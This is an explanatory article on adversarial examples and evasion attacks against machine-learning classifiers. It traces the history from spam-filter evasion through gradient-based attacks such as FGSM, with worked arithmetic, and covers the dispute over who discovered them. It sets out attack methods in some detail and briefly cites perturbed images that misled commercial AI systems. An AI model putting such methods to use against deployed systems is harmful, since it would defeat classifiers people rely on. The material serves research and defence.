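# Adversarial examples and evasion attacks on neural networks, and the dispute over the term "adversarial attack"

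## Classifiers, gradients and the stages at which a model can be attacked

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model produces a wrong output, without changing the model or its training data. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Most of the classic work used image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. For example, in *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a neural network on handwritten digits until it labelled 98.63% of unseen images correctly. The network labelled one of those images, a 7, correctly with a confidence of 0.9986. After they lightened some pixels and darkened others, none by more than 15% of the distance from black to white, the network labelled the image a 1 with a confidence of 0.7069.

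People can still read the altered digits. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the software library PyTorch, ran the same attack on digits from the same collection. Changes of this size were just starting to show, and people could still name the digit even when the changes were twice as large.

How people make such inputs and whether the inputs work on systems in real use both depend on how a classifier gets from pixels to a label. So does the question of whether the word "adversarial" should cover only inputs of this kind or also tampering with a model's training.

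### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel of a grey image holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each pixel of a colour image holds three, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Researchers on evasion usually divide these numbers by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1, and list them as a vector x with n entries. On that scale, the 0.15 in the example of the 7 is about 38 of the original 255 steps.

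Three public collections of labelled images recur throughout the literature. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The version of ImageNet most researchers mean holds about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, commonly cropped to 224 pixels square. The number of input values, n, is therefore 784 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for ImageNet. MNIST is easy by present standards, and a result on it is weak evidence about photographs. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet remain standard tests. For example, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet.

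A classifier is a function f that takes x and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, which training sets. Inside, the network computes one score for each of the k categories. These scores, z₁ to zₖ, are the logits, and f(x) is simply the category with the largest one. A further formula, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

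pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

People treat these as probabilities. The largest is the "confidence" in the example above, and it can be high even when the label is wrong.

The loss, written L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the model does on an image x whose correct label is y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the unaltered 7, the loss was −ln 0.9986, or about 0.0014. After the change, the model gave the label 1 a probability of 0.7069. This left at most 0.2931 for the label 7, so the loss rose to at least 1.23, more than 800 times its original value.

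The decision boundary between two neighbouring categories is the set of inputs at which their logits tie for the largest. The label changes only when x crosses a boundary. An adversarial example made from a correctly labelled image therefore lies across some boundary from the original, which shows that the boundary passes close to that image.

### Two gradients

The loss depends on the parameters θ and the image x, and a small change to any number in either will usually change the loss slightly. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises per unit increase in each number while everything else stays fixed. The loss has one gradient for θ and another for x. Training uses the first and an attack uses the second, which is most of the difference between them.

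Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, ∇θL. The training program shows the network some labelled images, computes ∇θL and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇θL

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this over the whole training set, often many times. It finds the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output backward.

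An attacker holds θ fixed and carries the same computation one step further back, to the pixels. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry for each number in the image. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems side by side, with δ for the perturbation, the difference between the changed image and the original:

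- Training: choose θ to minimise L(θ, x, y).
- Evasion: choose a small δ to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y).

Training moves the decision boundary; evasion leaves it where it is and moves the image.

The input gradient has uses besides attacks. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a similar gradient, that of one category's score, to find out which parts of a photograph a network relied on. One backward pass gave them a map of the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, and those pixels tended to lie on the object. An attacker can use the same map to choose which pixels to change.

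A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Take an image of four pixels, x = (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4), and a classifier with two categories, A and B. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b, with w = (−1, 2, 0, −2) and b = 0.2

It outputs A when s is positive and B when s is negative. For this image s = −0.5 + 1.6 + 0 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the label is A. Suppose A is correct.

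The gradient of s is x with respect to the weights and w with respect to the image. Raising a weight therefore changes s more where the pixel is bright, and raising a pixel changes s more where its weight is large. Since the loss for label A grows as s falls, an attacker should move each pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. For example, subtracting a tenth of w gives the perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2) and the new image (0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6). Now s = −0.6 + 1.2 + 0 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.4, and the label is B. The third pixel stays the same because its weight is zero, so changing it would not affect s.

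A deep network has no single w that applies to every input. The input gradient still describes how the loss behaves near x, but it changes as the image changes, and practical attack algorithms differ largely in how they account for this.

### Measuring a perturbation

Without some limit on δ the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the 7 with a picture of a 1. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it needs a way of measuring size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three measures in wide use, all of which go by the name of norms. For the toy perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2) they come out as follows:

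- ℓ0 counts the pixels that change, here 3. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling δ does not double the count.)
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares, here √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.3.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single entry, here 0.2.

Each norm permits a different kind of change. Under an ℓ0 limit, the attacker can alter only a few pixels but can turn them from black to white, which can leave obvious specks. An ℓ∞ limit allows changes to every pixel, as long as no pixel changes much. An ℓ2 limit allows either a few large changes or many small ones. Carlini and Wagner do not say which norm is best, and note that none of the three matches human perception exactly.

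Perturbation sizes also can't be compared directly across norms or image sizes. The budget for the 7 was ε = 0.15 in ℓ∞, and if all 784 pixels moved by the full amount, the ℓ2 size would be 0.15 × √784 = 4.2. A common ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255, or about 0.016. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) test classifiers trained to withstand changes of that size. The change per pixel is much smaller, but across 150,528 entries its ℓ2 size can reach about 6.1. A report that an attack succeeded "at ε = 0.1" is therefore of little use without the norm and the images.

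The direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", compared random noise with perturbations chosen by optimisation on MNIST. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. The optimised perturbations typically changed each pixel by only about 0.06 but reduced accuracy to zero.

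In the toy classifier, the score is a weighted sum of n pixels, so a random perturbation pushes some terms up and others down, and most of the effect cancels. A perturbation of the same ℓ2 size that follows the weights pushes every term in the same direction, and it moves the score roughly √n times as far as a random one typically does. That factor is 28 for an MNIST image and nearly 400 for an ImageNet image. This is only a first approximation for deep networks, which are not weighted sums, but it suggests why testing a model on noisy images gives little information about evasion.

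### What an attacker controls, knows and wants

Everything so far has assumed a finished model and an attacker who can alter the image, but other attackers may have more or less access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a predictive model's life into two stages. These are a training stage, in which an algorithm fits the parameters to labelled data, and a deployment stage, in which the model processes new inputs. Many researchers call them training time and inference time.

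| Stage | What the attacker controls | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Some training examples, perhaps with their labels | Data poisoning, which makes the finished model err |
| Training time, or delivery by a supplier | The parameters, or the code that produces them | Direct changes to the model |
| Inference time | The input | Evasion |
| Inference time | Queries only: the attacker submits inputs and sees outputs | Evasion by trial and error; extraction of private data or of the model itself |

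An attacker who controls a model's input can often query the model too, but not always. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes what a passing car's camera records but never sees the classifier's output. A customer of an online image service sees an output for every picture submitted and can use it to improve the next attempt.

Some attacks span both training and inference. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, so the attacker typically needs to influence both the training data and a later input. The naming dispute is about whether "adversarial" should refer only to attacks at inference time or also to attacks at training time.

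Attackers differ in what they know about a model as well as in what they control. White-box attackers know the model's parameters and can compute ∇ₓL exactly, but they do not alter the parameters in an evasion attack. Black-box attackers can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of grey-box cases between these, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters. They consider black-box attacks the most practical. They regard the white-box assumption as very strong, but useful for testing a system against the worst case.

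Carlini and Wagner called the white-box assumption realistic as well as conservative, because an attacker without access to a model can train a substitute, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Recent evidence supports this. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on public image models and used the resulting pictures to mislead commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without seeing those systems' parameters.

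Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, f(x + δ) ≠ y, so the attacker can raise the loss for the correct label. The attack on the 7 did this, and the resulting label happened to be 1. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a wrong label t that the attacker chose, f(x + δ) = t, so the attacker lowers the loss for t instead. In an example from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), where the choice of label plainly matters, a model that describes pictures in words mistakes a military tank for an ambulance.

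The difference in difficulty between targeted and untargeted attacks grows with the number of categories. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of terrier for another. Making it label the terrier a fire engine is usually harder. The choice of target label t also affects the result, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for each of their targeted attacks using a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label to reach and the hardest.

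## The first evasion attacks, from spam filters to deep networks

Spammers were the first people to evade learned classifiers. By 2003 many people sorted their email with Bayesian filters, which count how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, or "ham". A simple version gives each word a weight, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in ham. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message and blocks it if the total is above a threshold. This is a weighted sum like the four-pixel classifier above, with words in place of pixels. Graham pointed out in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that a sender can lower the total only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones.

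Paul Graham, an early advocate of these filters, expected the added words to fail. The words that count most in a message's favour, such as friends' names and work vocabulary, differ for every recipient, and he thought spammers had no way to find them out. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, tested this. He presented the results at a conference at MIT in January 2004 and later summarised them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006).

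Adding random words to a short spam got only 0.04% of the messages past the filter. Graham-Cumming then gave the sender feedback. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with different random words and a "web bug", a remote image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the message. He used the words from messages that got through to train a second filter, which a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) called "evil". The second filter gradually found a small set of words that could get a spam past the first, including "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Becker (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, an online discussion of the test, found these words "pretty strange", but they were presumably common in Graham-Cumming's own mail.

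The attack needed thousands of messages per victim, and anyone could stop it by turning off remote images. But in the same discussion Graham-Cumming reported an easier way to find good words. Of the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the internet, about 40% were "pure ham", though the method worked less well overall. Graham's assumption that spammers could not learn a recipient's vocabulary was wrong.

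Graham-Cumming called all this "poisoning", a common name for it at the time. In the terms used above it is evasion.

How well added words worked depended on the filter. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), made 1,000 variants of one short spam message by adding 100 common English words to each. The filter SpamBayes accepted 943 of them as legitimate, while another filter, CRM114, blocked them all. This test used only one base message, but a larger one also found that added words could get spam past a filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They found that random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already adding them. Words that were common in ordinary English text but rare in spam worked much better. An attacker with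 no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam past either one by adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30.

### The cheapest change that works

These attacks were recipes. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the contest into a mathematical game. The adversary earns a fixed amount for each spam that gets through and pays a cost for each change to the message. The adversary therefore wants the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold:

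minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total fall in the score ≥ the message's distance above the threshold

Dalvi and colleagues called the solution the "minimum cost camouflage". If it costs more than a delivered spam is worth, the adversary sends the message unchanged. The general problem is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem, but they found a fast approximation. When the adversary can only add words and every word costs the same, it can simply add the best words first.

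For each incoming message, the filter then identifies which original spams the adversary would have changed into that exact message, and counts their probabilities as evidence that the message is spam. A message with just enough good words to pass therefore becomes suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested an adversary-aware filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spams. When the adversary could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. This result depended on the generous assumption that the filter's designer and the adversary knew each other's costs and that the designer also knew the adversary's strategy. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the adversary-aware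 filter missed 164.

They also let the two sides play repeatedly, and in the word-adding version the filter's performance swung between two values indefinitely. Words that the adversary added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the adversary dropped them. The words then no longer indicated spam, and the adversary added them again a round later.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers rarely know how the filter works. They assumed an attacker who has only one blocked message, one accepted message and the ability to send test messages and see which get through. They asked how many tests this attacker would need to get a blocked message through with close to the smallest possible change.

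For a weighted sum of continuous features, the attacker can start from the blocked message and change one feature at a time to match the accepted one until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. A binary search on that feature's value then finds a point right beside the decision boundary. From there, the attacker measures how far each other feature must move to flip the label, which reveals the relative weights. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost.

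Words are harder, because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. However, a simple search always finds a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes to the spam as the best one. It starts from the accepted message and treats each difference from the spam as a change. It then removes changes, or replaces two with one, wherever the result still gets through.

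On filters trained with the Hotmail data, the search did better than its guarantee. Its disguises typically changed 10 to 17% more words than the optimum, and never more than 50% more. The typical disguise changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. The search needed a median of 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, and more than six million in the worst run. It never found a starting point in 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other.

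### Gradient descent against nonlinear classifiers

All of these results concerned linear classifiers, in which a good word lowers the spam score by the same amount in every message. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, whose response to one feature depends on the others, would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tried to evade a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the files. They attributed the robustness to a transformation that was "mathematically hard to invert". Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by two participants, recall reading this and asking what would happen if the attack were designed for a nonlinear classifier. An attacker can use the gradient to find which features to change, without inverting the transformation.

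Their answer was Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, with Šrndić and Laskov among the authors. The attack applies to any classifier that computes a smooth score, the discriminant function g(x), and calls x malicious when g(x) is positive and legitimate when it is negative. Starting from a malicious sample x₀, the attacker solves:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

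Here d measures the amount of change and d_max is the perturbation budget. The attacker uses the whole budget to push g as low as possible, rather than stopping once g falls below zero, because a sample that only just crosses the boundary is easy to catch by moving the threshold slightly.

The algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current x.
2. Take a small step in the opposite direction.
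3. If x is now more than d_max from x₀, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.

It stops when further steps bring almost no improvement.

There is a catch. Training constrains g only where there are training samples. Elsewhere its value is more or less arbitrary, and gradient descent can wander into such a region and get stuck before it reaches the legitimate side. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls x towards known legitimate samples x₁ to xₙ:

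minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and fades with distance, so the sum estimates how densely legitimate samples surround x. The number h sets how quickly k fades, and λ sets the term's weight. In the PDF experiment below, h was 10, so a legitimate file 10 changes away contributed e⁻¹, or 0.37, and one 50 changes away contributed e⁻⁵, or 0.007. Biggio and colleagues called the weighted sum the "mimicry" term. It makes the route less direct, so the attacker may need more changes, but it helps where g alone is a poor guide.

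They first showed the effect on MNIST digits, using a linear support vector machine (SVM), a weighted-sum classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training samples. They trained it on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. The attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier and could change an image of a 3 by up to 5,000 grey levels in total across its 784 pixels. Without mimicry, the classifier soon labelled the image a 7, though it barely resembled a 7, whereas with mimicry the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

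The more realistic test used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files. Each classifier's input was a list of how many times each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could increase these counts by at most 50 in total but could not decrease them, because removing an object from a PDF can break the file. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files and measured how many malicious files it missed.

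The attack almost always succeeded against a linear SVM once it had added 5 to 10 keywords. An SVM with a curved boundary was harder to evade. Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much harder still, but mainly because g was almost flat around most malicious files, which left gradient descent with little gradient to use. The mimicry term made the attack considerably more successful against both nonlinear types, but somewhat less effective against the linear SVM. The neural networks had seemed robust partly because the first attack was weak. When researchers tested defences, they would repeat the mistake of taking a weak attack's failure as evidence of robustness.

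Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the type of classifier and the keywords but had neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 other files, labelled them with the target's outputs, trained a substitute classifier on them and attacked the substitute. Without mimicry, the success rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

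### Imperceptible changes to images

Szegedy and colleagues came to the problem while studying what deep networks learn. The other half of their paper is about whether single units in a network carry more meaning than random combinations of units. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's label to see which parts of a picture mattered. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but got pictures that looked the same as the originals.

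For an image x and a chosen wrong label t, they posed this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label changes in jumps. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss for the target label, which changes smoothly:

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

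A large c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the label unchanged, while a small c allows a bigger change. They solved the problem for a series of values of c and looked for the one that gave the closest image with the label t. The solver was L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that chooses its steps by using its last few gradients to estimate how the function curves. The procedure would find the smallest perturbation exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). For neural networks it gives an approximation, so a smaller perturbation could exist. It was also slow, and much of the later work on gradient methods aimed to get similar results with less computation.

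Szegedy and colleagues tested networks of widely different sizes. On MNIST, they used classifiers with no hidden layer, networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input). For photographs, they used AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on unlabelled YouTube images. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network. For AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel (as a root mean square), less than two of the 255 steps from black to white. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

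Depth did not cause the vulnerability. A classifier with no hidden layer, which is just a set of weighted sums, was fooled by changes averaging 0.062 per pixel, and one with two hidden layers of 100 units by changes averaging 0.058. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a follow-up paper, notes that people often read the result as a flaw of deep networks even though linear classifiers have the same problem. The spam papers had already shown that linear classifiers could be evaded.

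Szegedy and colleagues then tested whether the examples would also fool networks they weren't made for. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, then trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The table shows the share of altered images that each network misclassified.

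| Images altered to fool | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise of similar size) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, with changes enlarged to 0.1 per pixel | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, with changes enlarged to 0.1 per pixel | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, with changes enlarged to 0.1 per pixel | 27% | 50% | 100% |
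| None (random noise of 0.1 per pixel) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, most of the perturbations transferred only weakly, though still two to four times as well as noise. After Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them by about two thirds, between 22% and 98% of the images fooled a network that had not been used to make them. This would be expected if different networks' boundaries are in similar but not identical positions. An image that barely crosses one network's boundary often fails to cross another's, but moving it further in the same direction takes it across both.

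Transfer between networks trained on the full collection was just as uneven. Images made to fool a network with two layers of 200 units caused an error rate of 20.3% in one with two layers of 100, but only 2.7% in the autoencoder classifier. The paper is therefore good evidence that transfer happens, but weaker evidence that the smallest perturbations transfer reliably. Later work used transfer deliberately against systems that an attacker cannot inspect.

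### High confidence or minimal change

In their 2013 papers, Biggio and colleagues fixed the size of the change and maximized the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer, while Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it.

The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows the difference. Its score for the image is 0.5, and its weight vector (−1, 2, 0, −2) has length 3, so the nearest point on the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5/3, or about 0.17. A minimal attack stops just beyond that point, with a score just below zero. An attacker who uses a full budget of 0.3 lowers the score to −0.4, with the perturbation worked out in that section. If the operator then lowers the threshold for label A from 0 to −0.2, the classifier labels the minimally perturbed image correctly again but still gets the other one wrong.

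Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A spammer or malware author has no reason to stop at the classifier's decision boundary, so a security test should assume that the attacker makes full use of the changes allowed. Biggio and Roli cite Carlini and Wagner, whose high-confidence attacks broke several defences that had withstood minimally perturbed examples.

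They also argue that minimal examples only support guarantees about the average perturbation. This seems too strong, because if a tester really finds the smallest successful change for each image, the evasion rate at a given budget is exactly the share of images whose smallest change falls within that budget. The arguments from moved thresholds and from transfer are better, and the enlarged perturbations in the table fit the argument from transfer.

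Finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification is useful in itself, because it measures how close the decision boundary comes to ordinary inputs. Researchers studied this problem in spam filters before they studied it in deep networks. Dalvi and colleagues' camouflage is the message that the filter accepts with the smallest total penalty for changed words, and Lowd and Meek searched for the same thing. Szegedy and colleagues posed the same kind of problem but used ℓ2 distance instead of that penalty.

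### Who was first

Many later accounts start with Szegedy and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, credits them with discovering the phenomenon and coining the term. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), another survey, makes the narrower claim that they were the first to attack deep neural network image classifiers. Biggio and Roli trace the field to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and reject the idea that it began in 2014.

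Biggio and Roli are hardly neutral, since both co-wrote the rival 2013 paper. Their timeline also favours them, because it goes by peer-reviewed publication, which puts Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. But Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on 21 December 2013, and Biggio and colleagues had presented theirs at a conference that September, about three months earlier. That gap is too short to suggest that either group copied the other. Biggio and Roli describe a parallel discovery from different premises, and say that Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, has explained it the same way in a talk.

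They are right on the larger point. Dalvi and colleagues had defined and solved an evasion problem by August 2004, Graham-Cumming had demonstrated a working attack seven months earlier, and spammers had been evading filters before both. The survey's claim that Szegedy and colleagues discovered the phenomenon is therefore true only if "the phenomenon" means imperceptible changes to images.

Biggio and colleagues have a better claim than Szegedy and colleagues to the first gradient-based evasion of nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, although they credit earlier work by Polina Golland with inspiring the method. They were also the first of the two groups to test a substitute model, but it was always of the same type as its target. Szegedy and colleagues varied both the network's design and its training data.

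Biggio and Roli overstate the 2013 paper's results when they credit it with the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms. Its digit experiment used a linear SVM, and the nonlinear classifiers appear only in the PDF tests.

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and were the first to show that a leading image classifier would mislabel a photograph after a change that people could not see. Earlier attacks had made noticeable changes, such as adding 30 words to a spam email or turning a 3 partly into a 7. The finding attracted many researchers, and by the end of 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 preprints on the subject from the previous two years.

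## How gradients produce adversarial examples

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 was slow because it needed many gradients for every image. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed it on a laptop at more than 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient, took 0.18 seconds on the same laptop and network. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced and named FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* in December 2014.

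### The fast gradient sign method

Very close to an image x, the loss behaves almost like a straight slope. Writing g for the input gradient ∇ₓL, this gives

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the largest possible loss with no entry of δ larger than ε. The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so only the sum matters. An ℓ∞ budget limits each entry separately, so the attacker can also maximise each term of the sum separately. The best δᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, and either way the term comes to ε|gᵢ|. In one line:

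δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker adds δ to the image and clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes δ from the loss for the chosen label t and subtracts it from the image.

The four-pixel classifier from the first section has weights (−1, 2, 0, −2) and gives its image a score of 0.5. The loss gradient for label A has the opposite signs, (+, −, 0, +). FGSM lowers the score by ε × (1 + 2 + 0 + 2) = 5ε, so any ε above 0.1 changes the label. With ε = 0.2, the score falls by 1.0. The first section's perturbation, (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2), has the same ℓ∞ size but lowers the score by only 0.9, because it changes the first pixel by half the permitted amount. That perturbation would be the better choice under an ℓ2 budget, where changing one pixel leaves less change available for the others.

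Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25. The change is visible, but they thought it fair because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits. A classifier with no hidden layer mislabelled 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% at ε = 0.1. Because of the rescaling, this ε isn't comparable with values on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

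Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. The ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. After FGSM with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples*. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, 0.007 is about one of the 255 steps from black to white, so people can't see the difference. The attack was designed only to make "panda" less likely, not to produce the label "gibbon" or high confidence.

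Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured the success rate of FGSM by running it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a later Google network. A change of 2 steps out of 255 halved the network's accuracy, and larger changes had little further effect. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, gives ImageNet error rates of 63% to 69% for changes of 2 to 32 steps, so the network still classified about a third of the images correctly even at 32 steps.

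### Why small changes add up

FGSM treats the loss as linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is also the reason adversarial examples exist. Take a linear classifier for ImageNet pictures, with 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight is +0.001 or −0.001 and that some picture has a score of +1.0. With ε = 0.01, about 2.5 steps out of 255, FGSM moves each input by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each input then contributes 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, and all the contributions have the same sign:

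150,528 × 0.00001 = 1.505

The score falls from +1.0 to −0.505 and the label changes.

If each input instead moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effect cancels, as the first section noted. A random sign has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent terms add up, so the sum of n random signs has a standard deviation of √n. Here √n is 388, and the score typically moves by

388 × 0.00001 = 0.004

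The aligned perturbation's n contributions all add up, while the random one's mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of about √n. The ratio between the two is the factor of √n in the first section. ε would have to be about 2.6 for random signs to typically move the score by 1.0, but the whole range from black to white is only 1.

In general, if the n weights have an average magnitude of m, the aligned perturbation moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers deliberately keep them nearly linear to make them easier to train.

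This explanation contradicted an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that highly nonlinear networks contain tiny pockets of wrong labels, scattered as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by varying ε along the FGSM direction for one digit. The logits of a maxout network were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of values. This suggests a broad region on the far side of a decision boundary rather than a small pocket, although the test covered only one digit.

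Goodfellow and colleagues' broader evidence comes from transfer between models. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, they should make the same mistakes. The researchers altered digits to fool a maxout network, then tested them on two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. When the maxout network and the simpler model were both wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The researchers accepted that linearity did not account for all the shared mistakes.

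### Objections to the linear explanation

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) noted a gap in the εmn argument: extra pixels increase the original score as well as the change in it, so the ratio of the two stays the same. They trained linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s, first on normal MNIST images and then on versions enlarged to 200 × 200, which have over 50 times as many pixels. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them mislabel 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the normal images and 31 for the enlarged ones. Spread over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

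The worked example above hides this problem by fixing the score at 1.0. With 150,528 weights of size 0.001, the highest and lowest possible scores are 150.5 apart, so a picture with a score of 1.0 is already very close to the boundary. The objection does not affect the √n ratio, so a large number of inputs still explains why a chosen perturbation does so much better than noise, but not why that perturbation can be so small.

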